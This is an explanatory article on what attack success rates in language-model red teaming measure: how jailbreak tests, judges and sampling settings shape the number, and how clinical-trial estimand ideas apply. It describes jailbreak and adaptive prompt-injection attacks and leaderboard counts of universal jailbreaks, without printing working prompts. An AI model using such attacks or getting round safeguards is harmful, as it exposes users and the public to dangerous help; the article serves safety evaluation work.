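# What an attack success rate estimates and how to report it

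## What is an attack success rate and how is one produced?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to make an AI system misbehave succeeded, according to whoever or whatever judged the responses. A rate of 40% on a set of 50 requests means the judge found that the attacker got the requested help or content for 20 of them. Researchers mostly use ASR to study large language models, the models behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and often add filters around them. ASR is the usual measure of how well these protections work against attacks.

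Attack success rates come from red teaming. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define red teaming as a systematic search, by people or teams assigned to it, for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. The report's glossary defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts that get around a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. Red teaming was used earlier in cybersecurity, where testers imitate realistic attacks to find weak points and learn what an adversary could do, according to *What is red teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming for AI.

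Researchers and practitioners agree more on which number to report. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and found that 66 used an attack success rate. The practitioners interviewed in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also put it among their main criteria, along with coverage and diversity.

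### From a request to a percentage

One example from Wan and colleagues begins with a base prompt, the request that states what the attacker wants, in this case a piece of fake news. Test sets hold tens or hundreds of base prompts. AdvBench, the set the reviewed papers reused most often, has 520.

Next, the tester applies the attack. Most attacks reword the request or add text to it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), one of the attacks Wan and colleagues ran, adds a string of characters to the end of the request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that some attacks leave the wording alone and change the system's settings. Many testers also send the base prompts unchanged, which gives them a baseline rate.

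The altered prompt then goes to the target system, which usually includes more than a model. A commercial chatbot also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and settings that control how the model generates text, and it may have input and output filters. A test of the model alone therefore has a different target from a test of the finished product, even if the model is the same. In the example, the target responds with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false.

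A judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded, and the answer depends on which judge is used. The simplest kind is a list of refusal phrases. Any response that contains none of them counts as a success, so the pizza headline does too. A safety classifier, a model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe, may or may not flag the headline, depending on whether its list of harms includes misinformation. A general language model's verdict also depends on its written instructions. A human reader could well conclude that the headline would fool nobody and that the attack failed. Of the 76 papers, 39 use classifiers, 35 use language-model judges, 14 use refusal phrases and 13 use human annotators, often in combination.

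Whatever the judge, its verdict becomes a label, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rate is the average of the labels. For *n* base prompts with one label each,

ASR = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *Jₙ*) / *n*,

where *Jᵢ* is the label for base prompt *i*. Wan and colleagues collected one response per AdvBench prompt from each of two Meta models under GCG, and the first author labeled them all by hand. Llama 2 had 22 successes in 520 responses and Llama 3 had 26, so the rates were 4.2% and 5.0%.

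The formula is this simple only when each base prompt gets one response. If the attacker may try several times, the tester must combine each base prompt's labels into one, commonly by counting the prompt as a success if any try worked. The result is then the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved at least once, which can be high even when most tries fail. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name "attack success rate" misleading for this reason.

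Much of the process now runs without people. The testing framework in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses one model to generate or transform the attacks, a second as the target, and a third as the judge, so the resulting attack success rate can reflect the behavior of all three models.

### Why the same request can get two answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A second run of the same prompt may therefore draw different tokens, and a difference early in the response can turn a refusal into an answer.

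Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Suppose only two tokens could open a response, "Sorry" with a score of 2 and "Sure" with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the response opens with "Sure" about 12% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts this to about 2%, and raising it to 2 increases it to about 27%. Greedy decoding, which testers usually write as temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling. A tester who used it would never see "Sure" come first and would record a refusal every time, even though the same system at temperature 1 starts to comply on about one try in eight.

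*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how common such changes are by giving 876 harmful prompts, with no attack applied, to four fairly small open models. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. This measure is sensitive, because a prompt counts even if only one of its 20 responses differs, and even if the difference is only between a refusal and a hedged partial answer. But the responses to some prompts were much more evenly split. One request for a copyrighted passage, for example, drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers.

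As expected, labels changed more often at higher temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of prompts changed label across the five runs at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 partly to hardware and partly to the judge. Small differences in how graphics processors round their sums can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. For one of the models, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0.

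A single response is one draw from a range of possible responses. Each base prompt has a per-prompt success probability, the chance that one attempt on it succeeds, but a test with one response per prompt shows only whether that attempt worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 unchanged requests to a model 100 times to show this variation. They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in the software they used. They argue that greedy decoding is a useful control, but that a safety assessment should not rely on it alone because it suppresses variation that occurs under common settings.

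### What people use the rates for

Attack success rates are used mainly for comparison. People who design attacks use them to show that a new method beats older ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight methods against three models on the same 50 requests to check whether such rankings can be trusted.

Other testers rank the systems. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a current example from the research organization FAR.AI. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a pool of known techniques and tried them on the leading models of July 2026, with requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as "universal" for a model if its attack success rate was above 75% in at least one of these domains. Grok 4.5 had 63 universal jailbreaks and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18, while Claude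 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. These counts summarize many separate success rates, each reduced to whether it passed the threshold, so a jailbreak that worked on 74% of the requests in its best domain would add nothing to a model's count.

Developers and outside testers also compare rates before and after a change, to show that a safeguard helped or that a new version is better protected. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, using jailbreaks that experts had put together. The number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains it stayed about the same or rose, so a reader who saw only the biology figures would overestimate how well protected the new version is.

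### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Each of these comparisons treats the number as more than a record of one test. Statisticians have terms for the difference, which an election poll can illustrate. A pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a candidate, and 540 say yes. The estimand is what the pollster wants to learn, the share of all voters who support the candidate. The estimator is the calculation, supporters divided by respondents. The estimate is the result, 54%. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* (Cro, Kahan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the estimate is a number and the estimand is the description of what that number represents, a distinction that applies in any field.

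The data do not determine the estimand. "All voters" might mean every adult with the right to vote, everyone on the register, or everyone who voted last time, and *Statistical Inference* (2016) uses this example to show that defining the population may take some thought. The same 54% could be a good estimate for everyone on the register but a poor one for the people who turn out.

In red teaming, the average of the labels is the estimator and the published rate is the estimate. Studies often don't state the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that studies move quickly from a loose idea such as "safety" to attacks, prompt sets, judges and a table of rates, without saying what the rates are supposed to measure. To state the estimand, a study would have to specify at least which harmful requests it covers, what the attacker is allowed to do, and what counts as harm.

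### Three claims that one number has to carry

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical example to distinguish the claims. A team tests its new jailbreak, T, and an existing one, C, on the same system and finds attack success rates of 65% for T and 40% for C.

"The judge counted more successes for T than for C in this test" is a descriptive claim about these prompts, this system with these settings, these responses and this judge. It is true if the team counted correctly.

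An inferential claim is that T would also succeed more often than C on requests the team did not try. To support it, the test prompts must represent some larger group of requests, and the gap must be wider than chance would produce. The judge could also create a gap by itself if it mistakes failures for successes more often with T than with C.

Most readers want to know whether T is the better attack or, when the comparison is between two systems, which system is safer. These are evaluative claims, and they hold only if the estimand measures something that can reasonably be called "better" or "safer". Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to medicine. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one, the new drug may still have worse side effects or cost too much for most patients. They also imagine a tester who defines undesirable behavior as any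 response that contains the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise and could be measured with almost no error, but the resulting rate would have no bearing on safety.

A significance test or confidence interval helps with the part of the inferential claim that concerns chance, but it cannot fix an estimand that is a poor proxy for safety.

Timm and colleagues report that they found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They infer from this that the two systems are more robust against the common attacks in their collection, but they do not call either system secure. This caution is warranted because their collection leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. They describe such attacks as powerful but often more complex and expensive.

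### Red teaming that needs no rate

Much red teaming does not need a percentage. A tester may only want to know whether a system can fail in a certain way, and one example answers that. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. Its value lies in the examples it produces, especially examples of failures that nobody had thought to look for. *Securing the AI Agent* makes a similar distinction within a single product. In its framework, testers check whether a particular flaw is present in most layers of an AI agent (a system that can use tools and act on its own), and they measure how often an attack works only for the model at the core.

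One successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but as Nguyen and colleagues note, it doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models or how much effort it takes. Collecting more examples doesn't produce a rate either, because people hunting for failures look where they expect to find them. A team that finds 30 harmful responses in a week of free exploration has 30 problems to investigate, but it can't calculate a success rate because nobody decided beforehand which requests to try or counted the ones that failed.

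## What quantity does an attack success rate estimate?

Chouldechova and colleagues formally define the estimand behind an attack success rate. Their position paper is mostly argument, supported by a few experiments on Llama 2 models.

### The probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker might target and how. Chouldechova and colleagues extend this to a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a success criterion *s*, a goal distribution *D* and a set of conditions *C*.

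The success criterion *s* takes a base prompt and a response and returns 1 if the response is truly harmful and 0 if it is not. It is called an "oracle" because testers generally cannot consult it. If a company's policy defines harm, *s* is the ruling an expert would give on whether the response breaks the policy. The judge in a test approximates *s* and can be wrong.

The goal distribution *D* gives every possible harmful request a probability, which is that request's weight in the attack success rate. The test set stands in for *D* the way 1,000 poll respondents stand in for an electorate.

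The conditions specify the attacker's resources, information and constraints. For example, they specify whether the attacker can develop an attack on the target system itself or must develop it on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

The tester also needs a rule for combining the results of several attempts on the same goal, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the aggregation. Together, the threat model and the aggregation define the estimand, which is a probability. In the simplest case, it is the chance that a request drawn at random from *D* gets a response that *s* counts as harmful. Changing the criterion, the distribution, the conditions or the aggregation changes the estimand, even if the target system stays the same and there is no measurement error.

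### Why the rate counts goals

The threat model assigns probabilities to goals, not to the attacks used to reach them. Suppose, for example, that an attacker wants a phishing email, malware and a recipe for a nerve agent. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 on the phishing prompt, 0.05 on the malware prompt and 0 on the nerve agent prompt. For each prompt, the attacker makes up to ten attempts and stops at the first success.

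On average, this takes about 2 attempts for the phishing email, 8 for the malware and all 10 for the nerve agent. Of these roughly 20 attempts, an average of 1.4 succeed, so the attacker achieves 47% of the goals even though only 7% of the attempts work. The 7% is low because most of the attempts go to the prompts that are hardest to break, and a refusal does this attacker little harm.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, counts responses rather than goals. It defines the attack success rate as the share of responses under attack that a judge classifies as violating, and uses the same share for unmodified prompts as a baseline. If every prompt gets the same number of attempts, the share of responses equals the average of the success rates on the individual prompts. If the number of attempts varies, as it does when the attacker stops early,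 prompts with more attempts count for more.

### Four quantities from three prompts

Write *pᵢ* for the per-prompt success probability of base prompt *i*, with success defined by *s*, and *K* for the number of attempts. For *n* prompts with equal weight, four quantities could all reasonably be what a reader wants to know:

One-shot rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *pᵢ*

At-least-once rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴷ]

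All-of-*K* rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *pᵢ*ᴷ

Breakable share = (number of prompts with *pᵢ* > 0) / *n*

The two middle formulas assume that attempts are independent and that *pᵢ* stays constant. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *pᵢ*, so *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴷ, and at least one succeeds in every other case. The assumption breaks down if an attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt. With ten attempts, the three prompts give these values:

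| Quantity | Phishing (*p* = 0.5) | Malware (*p* = 0.05) | Nerve agent (*p* = 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 |
| At-least-once rate, *K* = 10 | 0.999 | 0.401 | 0 | 0.467 |
| All-of-ten rate | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Breakable share | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

The same system therefore has a "success rate" of 18%, 47%, 0.03% or 67%, and all four figures are correct.

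The one-shot rate alone is not enough to work out the others, because they also depend on how success probabilities vary across prompts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against putting an average success rate into a formula meant for individual tasks. Doing so here gives 1 − (1 − 0.183)¹⁰, or about 0.87, almost twice the true value of 0.467. The result would be right only if all three prompts had the same success probability.

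The attack success rate also depends on how much weight each type of request gets. If phishing made up 80% of what attackers want, malware 15% and nerve agents 5%, the one-shot rate would be 0.41 instead of 0.183, with no change in the system. Milletarì and Kundu draw a related distinction between the average for a fixed benchmark and the average for the wider population of tasks. More attempts on the same prompts can make the estimate of the benchmark's average as precise as needed, but they provide no information about prompts outside the benchmark.

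People who evaluate AI agents on useful tasks have names for two of these quantities. "Pass@k" is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a task. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a program that works. *τ-bench* (2024), which includes customer-service tasks, introduced "pass^k", the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, because a business needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time.

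The breakable share is the hardest of the four to measure. Ten attempts on the malware prompt all fail about 60% of the time, and a tester who sees ten failures cannot tell the malware prompt from the nerve agent prompt. Doctors have the same problem with complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) cites a warning in medical work from 1983 that zero observed events do not show zero risk.

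The definition of a breakable prompt also needs a probability threshold. When software samples from a model's full vocabulary, every token has a probability above zero, so almost any prompt has some tiny chance of drawing a harmful response. Unless a filter or a restriction on sampling rules out such responses, the breakable share is close to 100% for every system and can't distinguish a good one from a bad one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines "behavior frequency" as the share of queries whose probability of producing a given behavior exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, two of the three example prompts count as breakable, and with 0.1 only the phishing prompt does.

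### Which decision needs which quantity

The one-shot rate applies to casual users who ask once and give up if refused. A product team that wants to know how often these users get harmful help would use the 18% figure.

The at-least-once rate is the relevant one for a persistent attacker. It is specific to an attempt budget, because it rises with *K*. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of goals on which the system withstands all *K* attempts, which measures the defender's reliability in the way pass^k does, but for refusals. The example system withstands all ten attempts on 53% of the goals.

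Some attackers need an attack that works every time. Someone who secretly runs a scam service on another company's chatbot, for example, might lose customers whenever the chatbot refuses. This attacker's chance of succeeding on ten requests in a row is the all-of-ten rate, 0.0003. A system that is quite vulnerable to a persistent attacker may therefore be nearly useless to this one.

A developer choosing what to fix needs the individual probabilities as well as a summary of them. Suppose the developer has time for only one of two repairs. Repair X lowers the phishing prompt's success probability from 0.5 to 0.05, and repair Y lowers the malware prompt's from 0.05 to 0. X cuts the one-shot rate from 0.183 to 0.033, while Y lowers it only to 0.167. X also looks better against an attacker with ten attempts, with an at-least-once rate of 0.27 compared with 0.33 for Y. But against an attacker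 with 100 attempts, the rate is 0.66 with X and 0.33 with Y, because both prompts can still succeed after X, while only the phishing prompt can after Y.

Milletarì and Kundu found this pattern with useful tasks rather than attacks. They compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards success, in five business scenarios. The share of single attempts that succeeded rose in all five, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. With five attempts per task, the overall difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Safety training could likewise greatly reduce the success rate of single attack attempts and still let a persistent attacker achieve nearly all the same goals.

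### When two rates can be compared

In a 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova and colleagues argued that people generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. Their later position paper allows a comparison if it meets two conditions.

They call one condition conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must make sense to compare, given the claim the comparison is supposed to support. Their medical example is a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More patients survive two years than three on almost any treatment, so the comparison would favor the new drug however many patients took part.

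The same mistake is easy to make when comparing attacks. In the three-prompt example, an attacker with ten attempts looks two and a half times as effective as an attacker with one, although both send identical prompts to the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one.

Two attack success rates with the same name can estimate different quantities. Suppose one attack template works only on the phishing prompt and another only on the malware prompt. An attacker who can choose a template for each goal achieves two of the three goals, while an attacker who must use the same template for every goal achieves one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for both kinds of rate.

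Comparisons between types of harm can also be incoherent. A system may have a higher attack success rate for adult content than for hate speech because the prompts about adult content were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts were representative of real users' requests, since the difference in rates would then describe what happens in use.

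The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure its own estimand. The judge has to agree closely enough with *s*, and the test prompts have to represent *D*. Using the same procedure for both rates does not ensure this. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer measures the old and new versions equally well. The same procedure is not always necessary, either. To measure toxic speech in Canada, testers need different prompts and judges for English and French, but they can still apply one definition of toxicity to both.

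A reader can check coherence from a paper's methods section if it explains how the authors calculated the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Validity is harder to check because it requires evidence about the judge and the prompts, and that evidence is never complete without direct access to *s*. It is more useful to ask whether the likely errors are small compared with the difference between the two rates than to classify a rate as valid or invalid.

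### The average and the worst case

All four quantities are averages over prompts, and an average may be the wrong target when one failure could be catastrophic. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, make this argument, noting that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. A system that fails on one request in a million would almost certainly score 0% on a test of 520 prompts, yet it would produce about 1,000 failures in a billion requests.

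They propose measures that concentrate on the extreme. "Worst-query risk" is the highest success probability among *n* queries, which is 0.5 in the three-prompt example. "Aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one response:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

The probability that at least one of the three prompts succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 × 1, or 0.525. This probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, even if each query has only a small chance of success.

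Jones and colleagues forecast these risks from a small sample of queries. They estimated the probability for each query, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to rank two similar systems. Most of their experiments used the probability of a particular output or keyword as a proxy for harmful help, and their simulated attackers did not adapt.

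The best reply to the objection is that the threat model does not require an average. A tester can keep the same success criterion, distribution and conditions and report the aggregate risk instead. The tester can also account for severity, either by counting only the gravest responses as successes or by weighting successes by their severity. The malware prompt contributes only 9% of the one-shot rate, but if a malware success does 100 times as much harm as a phishing success, that prompt accounts for 91% of the expected harm.

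Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) take the first of these approaches in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They score each response for severity and estimate the probability that the score reaches a threshold. They measured excessively long and repetitive output, which wastes computing power, but the same method would work for a harmfulness score.

This reply keeps the framework viable, but the worst case is still hard to measure. The highest probability in a sample of queries tends to rise as the sample grows, so a worst-query risk means little without the number of queries and the distribution they came from. Very small probabilities also take many attempts to detect. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of attempts needed by using importance sampling. Its method draws responses from a deliberately unsafe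 version of the model, which produces harmful ones more often, and uses them to estimate the original model's probability of a harmful response. The average remains a sensible target for moderate harms that occur often, but it is a poor one for a test that mixes phishing emails with nerve agents. Such a test needs a separate figure for the most serious goals.

### Attackers who adapt

Another difficulty is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to risk assessments, so the goal distribution can change. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker knows the ranking and always picks the middle attack, the attacks ranked most likely never happen. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, any ranking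 comes true, even a random one. Similarly, publishing a table of success rates could lead attackers to choose the category with the highest rate, which would change the distribution behind the overall rate.

Secrecy would not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can save 900,000 of them by concentrating the budget on the right attack, or 800,000 by splitting it, whichever attack comes. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, splitting the budget saves more lives than concentrating on B, an expected 576,000 compared with 540,000.

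Part of the answer is to separate a change of method from a change of goal. An attacker who still wants the phishing email but words the request differently has not changed *D*. That kind of adaptation belongs in the conditions, and testers can measure its effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) did so for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with attacks that adapted to the defense. Both figures are meaningful, but they are estimates for different attackers. The adaptive figure matters more for a security decision because a resourceful attacker will tailor the attack to the defense in use, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025)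 argues. However, it covers only the adaptive attacks that the testers tried.

Changes in attackers' goals are harder to deal with. For ordinary use, a developer can take the distribution of requests from real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses the frequency of a misbehavior in simulated conversations to predict its frequency after release, and the developer can later check that prediction. This approach is less useful for predicting attacks, because attackers' past requests may be a poor guide to what they will want once a new model or safeguard appears.

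In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) derive the distribution from a model of the attacker. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, draws many sets of values from them and works out the attacker's best action for each set. An action's probability is the share of draws in which it is the best one. The analyst can therefore define a distribution even for an adaptive opponent, but it depends heavily on the analyst's judgment, and Banks and colleagues admit that all versions of the method take significant effort.

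Brown and Cox's own remedy requires less knowledge. The defender specifies a range of plausible distributions and prepares for the worst of them. Suppose a tester cannot say how often attackers will pursue each of the three example goals, but is confident that each accounts for between 20% and 60% of attempts. The one-shot rate then ranges from 0.11, if attackers mostly want the nerve agent, to 0.31, if they mostly want the phishing email. The tester can report that range instead of the single figure 0.183, and a cautious developer would plan for 0.31.

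## How do clinical trials define what they estimate, and what carries over?

A threat model defines what an attack success rate should measure, but it may not cover everything that happens during a test. A filter may cut off a reply, or the provider may suspend the tester's account. The tester must then decide how to count the interrupted run, and this decision can change the rate by several percentage points.

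Clinical trials have a similar problem with patients who stop taking a drug or start taking another one. Drug regulators agreed on a way to deal with it in the International Council for Harmonisation's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1). Regulators and the drug industry set common technical standards through the Council, known as ICH.

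### Why regulators wrote the guideline

ICH's original 1998 guideline on trial statistics relied on the intention-to-treat principle. Analysts keep all patients in their randomly assigned groups and include their results even if they stopped taking the drug. This keeps the groups comparable, because randomization made them alike at the start. However, it measures the effect of being assigned a drug, while patients and doctors often want to know the effect of taking it.

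Analysts often mixed up the two. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), many analyses labelled intention-to-treat followed patients only until they stopped treatment. Some of these analysts may have estimated, without saying so, what would have happened if nobody had stopped. Others kept only the patients who followed the protocol, so the groups they compared were no longer alike. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) traces the new guideline to concern about such "per-protocol" analyses and to a 2010 report on missing data by the US National Research Council.

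ICH prescribes setting the trial's objective first, then defining the estimand, then choosing an estimator that suits it. A sensitivity analysis then checks how much the estimate depends on the estimator's assumptions. Ease of data collection should not determine the estimand.

### Four attributes or five?

ICH lists four attributes of an estimand. The treatment is the drug or course of action under study and its alternative. The population is the patients the question concerns. The variable is the outcome for each patient, and the population-level summary turns these outcomes into a single figure, such as a difference between two averages.

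The guideline also introduces intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that "affect either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements". Taking an extra drug affects interpretation, because the patient's result then reflects two drugs. Death affects existence, because a patient's blood sugar can't be measured after they die.

Experts disagree about whether intercurrent events are a fifth attribute of an estimand. Drury and colleagues count five attributes and say an estimand is incomplete without all of them. *Are estimands being correctly used?*, a review of British trial protocols, also counts five. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, count four and doubt that the guideline's drafters intended a fifth. The guideline's text supports their count. It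 lists four attributes, with a remark before the last that a precise treatment, population and variable will probably address many intercurrent events.

Both sides agree that the definition must make clear what happens to patients who have an intercurrent event. Their disagreement mainly affects the order of work. Hernán and colleagues object to listing events before describing the treatment in detail, because the description determines which events are departures from it. In their example, one patient stops taking a drug because he dislikes his doctor, and another stops because of serious side effects. If the treatment is "take the drug, but stop if serious side effects occur", the second patient has followed it. *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023) cites work by the statistician Daniel Scharfstein showing that a precise enough description of the treatment can make the concept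 of an intercurrent event unnecessary.

### One diabetes trial and five strategies

ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events, each corresponding to a different question. The AWARD-1 trial shows how much the choice of strategy can matter. It compared the diabetes drug dulaglutide with a placebo and other treatments. The outcome was the change over 26 weeks in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Patients whose blood sugar stayed too high could get additional drugs, known as rescue medication.

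*Defining Estimands Using a Mix of Strategies to Handle Intercurrent Events* (Qu, Shurzinske and Sethuraman, 2020) reanalyzed the data. Of the 141 patients on placebo, 23 (16%) took rescue medication or stopped treatment because it was not working well enough, compared with 10 of the 280 (4%) on the lower dose of dulaglutide.

Under the treatment policy strategy, the analyst uses every patient's HbA1c at week 26, whether or not they took rescue medication. HbA1c fell by 1.29 percentage points on dulaglutide and by 0.64 on placebo, so the drug's estimated advantage was 0.65 points. This is the effect of assigning patients to dulaglutide and then treating them as needed.

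A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the event. It gave estimated falls of 1.26 points on dulaglutide and 0.41 on placebo, a difference of 0.85. The drug looks about 30% more effective than under treatment policy, mainly because the placebo result no longer includes the effect of the rescue drugs. The two analyses also filled in missing values differently, which may account for a little of the gap. ICH warns that the hypothetical scenario needs a precise description. For example, "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none was available or that the patient did not need any.

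A composite variable strategy makes the event part of the outcome. The trial could define success as reaching a target HbA1c without rescue medication, so anyone who needed it would count as a failure. The strategy is harder to apply to a continuous measurement, because the analyst has to choose a score for the event. Drury and colleagues call such a score somewhat arbitrary and note that trials using different scores are hard to compare.

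The while-on-treatment strategy uses only measurements from before the event. For a patient who started rescue medication in week 14, the outcome could be the last HbA1c value before that week. The method is simple, but it compares patients after different lengths of treatment. Hernán and colleagues argue that it is an instruction for handling data and does not define an estimand.

A principal stratum strategy changes the population, for example to patients who would not need rescue medication on either dulaglutide or placebo. Nobody can identify these patients with certainty, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Comparing the dulaglutide and placebo patients who did not need rescue would not answer the same question, because the placebo patients among them probably have milder diabetes.

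A trial can use different strategies for different events. Qu and colleagues propose a mixture. Patients who stop because of side effects count as getting no benefit, and the analyst estimates how the others would have done if they had completed the treatment. In AWARD-1 this gave a difference of 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 from a purely hypothetical strategy, because only about 6% of each group had events related to side effects.

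Researchers still disagree about which strategy should come first in a publication. Troxel and colleagues (2026), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, recommended that the main text of trial papers report only treatment policy results, partly because hypothetical results rest on assumptions that the data cannot test. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, reply that treatment policy results also need such assumptions whenever patients leave the trial and nobody knows what treatment they received afterwards. They are right that no strategy is free of assumptions, but a treatment policy result needs very little guesswork if the researchers follow nearly everyone to the end of the trial.

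### Events and missing data

ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data. A patient who stops taking the drug but still comes in for blood tests has had an intercurrent event, but no data are missing. A patient who leaves the trial may have missing data. The estimand specifies how to account for intercurrent events, and the statistical analysis addresses missing data.

Whether a value is missing therefore depends on the question. If nobody measures HbA1c after a patient starts rescue medication, the week-26 value is missing for a treatment policy analysis, which needs it, but not for a composite analysis, which already counts the patient as a treatment failure.

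Poor records can hide an intercurrent event. ICH gives the example of "loss to follow-up", which may mean the patient stopped taking a drug that was not working. It recommends planning in advance to record why data are missing.

### A version for machine learning

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the guideline to tests of machine-learning models. Their estimand also has four parts. The scope is the population of cases the evaluation should cover, the metric is the measurement on each case, and the aggregation combines the measurements. The fourth part is a strategy for acquiring and handling data, including missing or inconsistent labels. They mention intercurrent events as a concern of the trial guideline but do not include them in their own definition.

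They illustrate the need for the framework with "rank reversals", in which an evaluation ranks the worse of two models higher. In one example, they trained two simple models to predict house prices from a random sample of 2,000 California census districts. Across all 20,640 districts, the typical error was about $200,000 for a linear model and $74,000 for a decision tree. They estimated these errors by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest. In 75.3% of 50,000 repetitions of the whole procedure, the linear model had the lower estimated error, even though the estimates were close to correct on average.

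The cause was a few very unusual districts. For some of them, the linear model predicted values millions of dollars below zero, but most samples did not include those districts. Because mean squared error gives large errors so much weight, these few cases determined the true ranking. An ordinary attack success rate is less vulnerable to this problem, since a label of 0 or 1 limits how much one prompt can contribute. A rate that weights successes by severity could be just as vulnerable if the test set happened to omit the few prompts with the gravest consequences.

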